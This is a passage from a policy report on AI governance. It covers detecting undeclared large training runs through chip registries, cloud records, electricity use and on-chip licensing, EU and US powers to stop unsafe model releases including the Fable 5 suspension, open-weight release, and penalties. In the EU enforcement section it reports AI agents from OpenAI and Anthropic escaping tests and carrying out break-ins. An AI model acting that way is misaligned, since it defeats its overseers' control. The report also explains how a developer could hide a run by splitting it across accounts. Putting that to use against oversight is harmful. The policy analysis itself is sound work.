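The 2023 executive order that Trump later revoked also called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them before the revocation. Ansari treats the order as evidence that cloud reporting is feasible, but an unfinished rule is not enough to establish that.

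A narrower American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to deliver advanced chips if it knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The threshold is about the maximum computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips installed years ago if their owner starts to serve such a customer.

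To show that it doesn't know of a forbidden use, the supplier must collect records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't give enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before delivery. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and advises clients that the government will presume they knew of a forbidden use. The rule therefore makes chip suppliers enforce customer checks on foreign companies that American inspectors can't easily visit.

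A test based on where a customer has its headquarters doesn't help much with carelessness. A cautious Chinese laboratory needs its supplier to get a licence, while a reckless start-up in Texas can rent as many chips as it can afford.

Developers can also report their own training runs. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will pass it. Ansari points out that the EU, the UK and the United States all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. A dishonest developer can leave a run out, so these reports, like licences, mainly help investigators rule out honest developers.

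### Electricity, heat and visits

BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kW during training. Frontier training runs draw far more power steadily for weeks or months. An electricity company can see this on its meters, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. Neither method can show whether the computers are training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

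EU data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment already report their energy use every year, though for energy policy. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose both their power use and their imports of AI chips. Officials can learn more from the two figures together than from either alone. If a site uses 14 MW but has declared only 1,000 chips, its operator needs to explain the discrepancy.

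Software can distinguish types of computing job more precisely from inside a data centre. In one test, classifiers used signals such as power draw and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The users in that test weren't trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method on users who are.

Inspectors can count the chips at a site and ask to see the records. Ansari rates inspections as deployable now, but they take a lot of staff, and inspectors have to know which building to visit.

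### Chips that need permission to run

A hardware-enabled mechanism would build the monitoring into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed design. It puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor that can read all the data and instructions going in and out. This "guarantee processor" can sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train. The owner could show the statement to a regulator without revealing the model's design.

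The same processor could enforce a time-limited operating licence. For example, it might need an update every three months and would stop the chip from working if none arrived. If somebody broke the seal, the device would erase its secret keys and could burn out tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

Another design by Petrie has no enclosure and scatters thousands of small locks across the chip. Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. A milder proposal would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence ran out. The cheapest option is to reuse the counters already in H100s, but Nvidia designed these to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against deliberate cheating.

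None of the on-chip meters has a working prototype for this purpose. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature. A programme that started at the end of 2026 would therefore become useful sometime between about 2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

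Security may not need to be perfect. Ansari argues that against a company or a criminal group, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but it could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious danger from a state is a secret flaw inserted into every chip at the factory.

### Employees who report their employer

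Staff know things that no meter records, such as whether managers skipped a test or lied to the landlord about what the building was for. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report that the company poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to investigate. Large frontier developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law applies whether or not the company has come forward.

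The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as electricians or sales managers, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report that their employer has broken a law. A licensing law would help them, because training without a licence would be a clear breach that any employee could report. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

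Federal protection for AI whistleblowers in the United States has only been proposed. Crowell & Moring lists it among the plans of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and won a seat in Congress in November. Another proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act of 2025, would pay people who report chip smuggling a share of the resulting fines. Such rewards could matter a great deal to employees of AI companies, who may lose valuable shares by speaking up, but would matter less in a small criminal group whose members all want the same thing.

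### Would anyone notice a run of 10^26 FLOP?

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the state laws, and doesn't want to tell anyone. It has 10,000 chips of the H100 class. Each can do about 10^15 operations per second, but in practice the chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so the developer gets 40% of that. The run takes

10^26 / (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

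or about 290 days. With cooling and the other equipment, each chip accounts for about 1.4 kW, which makes 14 MW in total. That is as much electricity as more than 10,000 American homes use, but some data centres now draw hundreds of megawatts.

How visible this is depends on how the developer arranges the work:

| Check | One site, one cloud customer | 20 accounts at different cloud companies | Own chips in ten buildings |
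|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Show only that the cloud company bought chips | The same | Show 10,000 chips, unless the developer used many resellers |
| Cloud records | 69 million chip-hours under one name | About 3.5 million chip-hours under each of 20 names | Nothing |
| Electricity | 14 MW, possibly inside a much larger site | 0.7 MW per account | 1.4 MW per building |
| Satellite images | A data centre, purpose unknown | Nothing unusual | Probably nothing unusual |
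| Location checks | All chips where they should be | All chips where they should be | Ten addresses, if the developer installs the software |
| Employees | Know about the run | Know about the run | Know about the run |

In the first arrangement, the cloud company would almost certainly notice the training run. If it counted chip-hours and set a warning at a tenth of the threshold, the warning would come after 29 days, with most of the training still to do. But if both companies are American and the chips are in the United States, no federal law requires the cloud company to tell the government. The 2023 executive order would not have required a report on the cluster either, because its reporting duty for clusters applied only above 10^20 operations per second, and this one reaches a tenth of that.

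If the developer had its headquarters in China and rented the chips in Malaysia, the November rule would apply, because 10,000 chips are about 13 times the limit. With only 750 chips, the run would take more than ten years.

Splitting the work over 20 accounts makes it much harder to detect, because each account has only 500 chips and each cloud company sees only a medium-sized customer. Money launderers similarly break a large deposit into small ones. An analysis by the research organisation RAND showed that BLOOM's training could in theory have been hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. To counter this, cloud companies can pool their records, or at least ask who owns each customer, since the 20 accounts probably lead back to the same people or bank.

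Splitting the run would also make training harder for the developer, because chips that train one model normally exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods need much less communication. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained across several continents with the sites synchronising only once every 38 minutes. That run took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the run in the example, and researchers don't yet know whether such methods can work at the scale of frontier models. If they can, the third arrangement becomes the most worrying, because no cloud company is involved and each building uses about as much power as a small factory.

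### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, used press reports and other public evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in one three-month period of 2025.

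Ansari quotes a more relaxed view from the policy researcher Haydn Belfield, who wrote that most assessments consider the diversion of chips "relatively small and insignificant". The two views differ partly in what they compare the number of chips to. A hundred thousand chips may be a small share of what a large country needs, but even the low estimate of 10,000 would be enough for the run in the example if one developer had them all.

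In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. A registry would have lost track of those chips if it relied on labels, but might not have if it used an identity inside each chip.

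The best-known recent case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American officials began investigating it in 2024 because they suspected it of passing restricted chips to buyers in China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed the chief executive.

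The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to sell these companies controlled goods, which the department will normally refuse. The department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed says it has acted lawfully. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that Alibaba, which owns one of the other companies, denies that its subsidiary diverted chips and plans to challenge the listing.

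The allegations remain unproven. Officials had a suspicion, the seller's records and an inspection by the middle of 2025, but they took more than another year to act in public. Better tracking wouldn't have removed that delay. Lau and colleagues relay a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

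Export controls also help find developers only while governments want to restrict the chips. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about six times the median estimate of how many are smuggled in a year. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped deliveries of the H200, the most advanced chip it could send.

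Congress is now moving towards stricter rules. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- The **Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad.
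- The **AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months. (Lau and colleagues describe a version with a permanent ban.) It would also restrict the rental of chips in other countries to Chinese AI firms.
- The **Match Act** would tighten controls on the machines that make chips.

By 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of passing. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia announced its own tracking software three days before Scott's approval, which makes that objection harder to defend.

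### What the checks would miss

A law requiring new chips to carry a meter would not cover chips already in use. Some of those chips could still run location checks, because H100s contain a secure component that could support them. An owner with something to hide won't install the software, but if a registry lists the chip, a missing location report is a reason to send an inspector. Older chips also wear out and fall behind newer ones, but the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so an old chip can still become more dangerous.

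Governments may have only a limited time to require monitoring in chips. They could do so today because so few companies make the chips, but China is investing heavily in its own factories, and a Chinese chipmaker would have no reason to add American monitoring.

A larger gap comes from the way people now use models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try many times. A developer could do the smaller training run on 100 chips in 290 days, drawing about as much power as BLOOM's training did. No cloud company or utility would find this unusual. Most of the computing would happen later, when people used the model.

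Cloud companies could check the customers who run models as well as those who train them. Checking those who run models is harder, because training usually involves a few large customers with long contracts, while people and programs send huge numbers of small requests to finished models. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 methods for monitoring or restricting the use of models rely on technology already in commercial use. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and they are much less effective when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

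### False alarms, secrets and control

When secret training runs are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly legitimate jobs. Suppose that cloud companies run 10,000 large computing jobs a year, of which ten are secret training runs and the rest are weather forecasts and other legitimate science. A classifier that correctly identifies 95% of each group would flag nine or ten of the secret runs and about 500 of the harmless jobs, so only about one flagged job in fifty would be a secret training run. A flag would be far too weak as evidence to justify cutting a customer off, but it could justify a phone call. If large training runs needed a licence, the cloud company could ask for the licence number or an explanation, and most honest customers could answer within a day.

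This information is sensitive. A list of who is training what would interest competitors, and a registry of chip locations would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. Counting chip-hours reveals much less than reading a customer's code, so it makes sense to start with chip-hours and ask for more only when the numbers look odd. Watching how people use finished models is more intrusive, since their questions can include medical and legal problems. Ansari doubts that better engineering will remove the conflict between verification and confidentiality, because stronger proof generally requires someone to see more.

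Chips that need permission to run create a different danger, because whoever grants the permission can shut down other people's computers. Petrie and colleagues designed the tamper response so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But if a chip stops working unless it is updated every three months, the authority that issues the updates can disable it by withholding them. Countries that import chips are unlikely to accept the US government having this power, which a corrupt official or a hacker could also abuse. One proposal would require several governments to approve, although nobody has worked out the details. Petrie and colleagues also discuss permanent exemptions for certain kinds of work, which would limit how much an abuser could switch off.

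The legal basis for some of the monitoring is also uncertain. American export law covers goods, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that it did not cover selling computing power as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that the bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought the law had to change. The bureau now maintains that rules from 2023 already prohibited Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, so data centres that relied on its old advice have good grounds to object.

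If the AI Overwatch Act passes with its remote access provisions, it could give this monitoring a firmer legal basis for foreign customers. But an American cloud company would still have no federal duty to report an American customer with 10,000 chips and no safety plan.

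## Stopping an unsafe release

If investigators learn on Monday that a developer will release a dangerous model on Friday, they need a law that lets them order the developer to stop, and evidence that meets the law's standard of proof. Before Friday, the order has to reach someone who controls the model and has a reason to obey. The developer also needs a way to challenge the order in court, since officials can make mistakes or use the power against a company they dislike.

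These requirements conflict because good evidence takes time to collect, and a hearing before the order gives a malicious developer time to publish. The European Union has written a detailed procedure for stopping a release. The United States has no law for this purpose, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to stop a model within hours.

### The EU's enforcement ladder

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Developers don't need its approval before a release, so the Commission has to step in if it objects. Its powers run from asking questions to imposing fines:

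| Step | What the Commission can do | When it can do this |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | To check whether a developer follows the Act |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | If the answers are insufficient, or a scientific panel warns of systemic risk |
| Required measures (Article 93) | Ask the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk | For risk reduction, after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" |
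| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Ask the developer to limit supply, end it, or take the model back | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After an intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal at an earlier step |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the information request the foundation of the whole structure, because the AI Office, the European Commission department responsible for these rules, can't judge a model without information about it.

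If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code and access to the servers that run the model. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record the tests, since a developer that knew the testers' questions could train the model to pass. Before it appoints outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with AI developers in the previous year.

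*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to add safeguards to a model or remove it from the market. Removal can mean withdrawal, which ends further supply, or recall, which takes back or disables what customers already have. Before either request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If a developer whose model poses systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter.

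The measures in Article 93 are formally requests, backed by the threat of a fine. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a start-up with few sales. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and show it the documents behind the findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

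A developer could release a model long before the Commission had taken all these steps. The 2026 regulation therefore lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the AI Act, meaning evidence that would establish a breach if the developer did not rebut it. The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, so releasing a plainly dangerous model would often breach it.

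A company could challenge the legal basis of the shortcut. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so the company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature never granted. Under the EU treaties, a lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the decision it challenges, so the model would stay off the market during the case unless the court ordered otherwise.

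### How far the Commission has climbed

By early December 2026 the Commission was still on the first step. It sent its first information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Other questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but a developer of a general-purpose model risks a fine if it ignores one.

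In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many break-ins their agents had carried out that summer, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. This was more than four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, though the Commission had no enforcement powers for the first two weeks of that period.

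Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies can dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but thinks they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. An authority that has to wait until then can only punish an escape after it happens. The Commission may have a better argument in Article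 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks, including those that arise from development.

The Commission is also limited by staffing. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit can bring in outside experts, but it would have little time if several companies released new models in the same month.

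The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). European civil-society groups still want the Commission to go further. In November, several signed an open letter urging EU leaders to use every measure, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

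The procedure could still stop a dangerous release despite its slow start. The incidents were over by the time the Commission could act, and nobody has reported that it tried to stop an imminent release. But the Commission has not yet used its fastest power, so a developer would have some reason to doubt that it ever will.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

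Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive. It required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

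The directive took effect immediately and did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone worldwide, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that one customer's script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order.

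The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic says that by that evening, officials had offered only verbal evidence that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The source turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit code, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the order took away an ability that people could easily get elsewhere. But this account comes from a company that wanted its product back, and the government did not give a comparably detailed account when it issued the order.

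On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the interruption at two weeks, while The Next Web, in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, puts it at roughly three. The general public was without Fable 5 for a little under three weeks, according to Anthropic's dates.

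To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. However, the new classifier also stops harmless programming work more often.

Anthropic also promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards
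- tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work with the rest of the industry on a voluntary testing standard

Some of these promises continued existing work. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No American law required Anthropic to have a licence before it released the model, though Lutnick described the process as an official would describe licensing.

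### Using export law to stop a model

The case is encouraging in that it shows a government can quickly stop a hosted model if the developer is a domestic company that intends to obey. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the case the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

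But export law is about who receives a technology, and danger often has little to do with the recipient's nationality. Under the directive, Anthropic could have kept serving an American criminal while cutting off a Canadian engineer repairing a hospital's software. It would also have had to lock out its own foreign staff, who might have helped fix the safeguards. The directive worked as a general safety measure only because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones. A company that had already verified its users' nationalities could have complied and left the model running for millions of Americans.

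Export law also set no test that Anthropic could pass. The company objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. It could not count on a quick hearing either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind Commerce's controls, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim.

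The power may be weakest against the careless developers the government would most need to stop. American export rules generally don't cover software that is already public, so a developer that put its weights online before the letter arrived could argue that there was nothing left to control.

In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic supported a power to block releases if the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI was in a similar position that month because the government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), both companies wanted a formal review process instead of case-by-case decisions.

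*Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also asks for a predictable process but doubts that governments should intervene at all. It fears that established companies would capture the process and that only a few models would get through. It also expects other countries to build their own frontier models, or find less restrictive suppliers, if Washington can cut them off. (The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, sits on Amazon's board.)

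### Proposed powers in Congress

Three American proposals would provide a power designed for AI, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

The **FRONTIER Act**, the House bill that Lori Trahan is rewriting, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would replace the nationality test with a test of danger and make clear who decides. The word "imminent" is a problem because someone who downloads a dangerous model might need a year to make a weapon with it. The catastrophe would then not be imminent when the developer publishes the weights, even though stopping the release may be the last chance to prevent it. Congress could solve this by letting the Secretary act when a release is about to make a catastrophic risk impossible to control.

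The **AI Kill Switch Act** concerns the developer's ability to obey. Soares describes the idea as giving developers the option to suspend or shut down their models when they face severe risks. This is useful for agents, which can keep working on many machines after a company closes its public website. But a switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to establish that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The requirement could amount to a ban on open-weight models, since a developer can't switch off other people's copies. The bill's effect on these models depends on its exact definitions and exemptions.

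The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, a Senate bill from Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would give the courts a role in blocking unsafe models. Talks on the bill stalled in September. Requiring a judge to approve an order in advance is a strong check on officials, and American courts can act quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. If courts only review orders afterwards, officials can act sooner, but a wrongly blocked company loses customers while it waits for a ruling.

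A court has stopped a publication on grounds of catastrophic risk before. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the *Progressive* from printing its article about the hydrogen bomb. Six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information, the government dropped the case and the magazine printed the article. The court had acted fast enough, but its order bound only the parties to the case, so it did not cover the newspaper.

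None of the three was law by early December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas a final bill would include. Once Democrats take control of the Senate in January, Thune and Cruz will no longer decide what it considers.

### Why timing decides the matter for open weights

The Fable 5 order worked because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic controlled, directly or through cloud partners.

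If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have been too late. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, downloading it takes

8 × 10^12 bits / 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or about two hours and 13 minutes. A faster connection of ten gigabits per second cuts this to about 13 minutes. Commerce's order took more than four and a half hours to reach customers, and the government needed time before that to learn of the problem and write the letter. By then, people in many countries could have had complete copies.

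In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked some websites to remove them, but copies stayed in circulation.

An authority therefore has to decide about an open-weight model before the developer uploads it. At that point, its evidence is the developer's tests, if the developer ran any, and whatever outside testers could learn in time. With a hosted model, officials can also consider evidence from the first days of real use, as the Commerce Department did with the Amazon report.

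### What an order can still do after publication

Some measures still help after the weights are public, mainly by making the model less convenient to get or use.

Officials can order hosting sites to remove a model's weights. Removal within the first hour may prevent many downloads, and even later removal stops people who would have tried the model out of curiosity. An order doesn't remove copies from file-sharing networks, and a foreign site may refuse to comply. Anyone who already has the weights can also upload them again under another name.

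Cloud companies are a better target when the model is large. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and most people would have to rent those. A government could forbid cloud companies from running the model and require them to search for its files. But a customer can hide the model by altering the weights slightly, and compression can cut the number of chips needed by half or more. This check also does not cover a model small enough to run on a laptop.

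A ban on commercial use would be easy to enforce against banks and software companies, which have lawyers and auditors. It would also reduce what a developer can earn from a careless release, which might discourage future ones. But hospitals and security firms would have to give up the model, and the ban would do almost nothing to stop the criminals who prompted the concern from using it.

Releasing a model in stages works better because the irreversible step comes last. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse. A developer today could first sell hosted access, then let selected researchers work with the weights on secure servers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming had turned up. Officials could object at each stage. But the last stage still lets people retrain the model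 without supervision, which may reveal abilities nobody had seen.

### The case for open release

Publishing a model's weights can help criminals, but it also has large benefits that a ban would lose. Outside researchers can study how the model behaves and repeat one another's experiments. A hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Small firms and poorer countries can adapt it to their needs. Open models also give a handful of companies less control over who may use AI.

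Open models cannot be recalled, which also protects their users from a government that recalls models without good reason. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic's customers lost the model in one evening because of a disagreement they had no part in. Someone running an open model on their own machine would have been unaffected.

Defenders of openness also argue that a release should be assessed only by the danger it adds to what people can already do. Anthropic used the same argument about its closed model when it showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an advisory agency, took a similar approach. It found too little evidence to restrict open weights at the time and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks.

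That advice came almost two years before Mythos. Comparing each release only with the previous one can also mislead. Each of ten releases might add too little danger to seem worth stopping, yet the tenth model could be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Comparing releases with what was available on a fixed date would show this, and so would a fixed limit on public models' capabilities.

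Models well below the frontier also provide most of the benefits of openness. A hospital that wants to summarise records privately doesn't need a model that can break into an operating system. The case for open release is therefore strong for the great majority of models and weak for the few with severe abilities that defenders haven't prepared for. Open models tend to catch up with closed ones, so restricting the release of those few would mostly give defenders more time to prepare.

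### Which mistake costs more

Officials can block a model that was safe or allow one that was dangerous. Some simple arithmetic helps to compare these mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that a block would prevent if it is, and B the benefit that people would lose if it is safe. Blocking does more good than harm on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or

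p > B / (B + H)

Suppose the harm from a dangerous open-weight model would be 99 times as large as the benefit from a safe one. Officials should block the release if the probability of danger is above 1%. Now suppose the developer hosts the same model instead, and officials could switch it off in time to avoid nine-tenths of the harm. Blocking it beforehand would prevent only the remaining tenth, so officials should block it only if the probability of danger is above about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why evidence that justifies blocking an open-weight release may not justify blocking a hosted service.

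The probability of danger needed to justify a block also depends on how long the block lasts. If people would use the model for a year, a two-week pause takes away roughly a twenty-sixth of the benefit. If two weeks of testing would settle whether the model is dangerous, the probability needed to justify pausing the open release falls from 1% to about 0.04%.

This last result is worrying because an official could use it to justify pausing almost any release by imagining a large enough disaster, and could do so again two weeks later. Nobody knows H or p well enough to trust a calculation with such small probabilities. B is also easy to underestimate because it includes safety benefits. From 12 June until at least 26 June, the organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses went without it, while attackers could still use other tools.

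A good law would therefore accept weak evidence only for a short time. It could let officials order a developer to delay a release for 14 days if they name a specific danger and a test result, or a missing test, that supports their concern. To extend the order, they would have to persuade a judge with evidence that the developer had seen and could answer. If the order lapsed, the developer could go ahead with the release.

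Officials can often avoid part of the choice between allowing and blocking an open-weight release by delaying publication of the weights while letting the developer offer hosted access. The developer can then still shut off access if the model turns out to be dangerous. If it turns out to be safe, most users will have lost little, though people who need to run it privately will have had to wait.

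## Making violations costly

A developer that ignores an order or skips a required test may gain months on its competitors. A government can deter this by fining the company, letting the people it harms sue it, or prosecuting the managers who made the decision.

### When a penalty deters

A developer that weighs costs against benefits will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty, and G is what the developer would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a company could gain $500 million by releasing a model before it has finished the required tests, and the chance of punishment is 50%. The penalty then has to exceed $1 billion.

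California's cap of $1 million per violation is far below that. The company would pay $500,000 on average, and even if it were certain to be punished, the fine would equal only 1/500 of its gain. A daily fine is stronger. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill would charge violators at least $1 million per day, according to a summary by Congress Docket. At that minimum rate, the fine would take 1,000 days to reach $1 billion.

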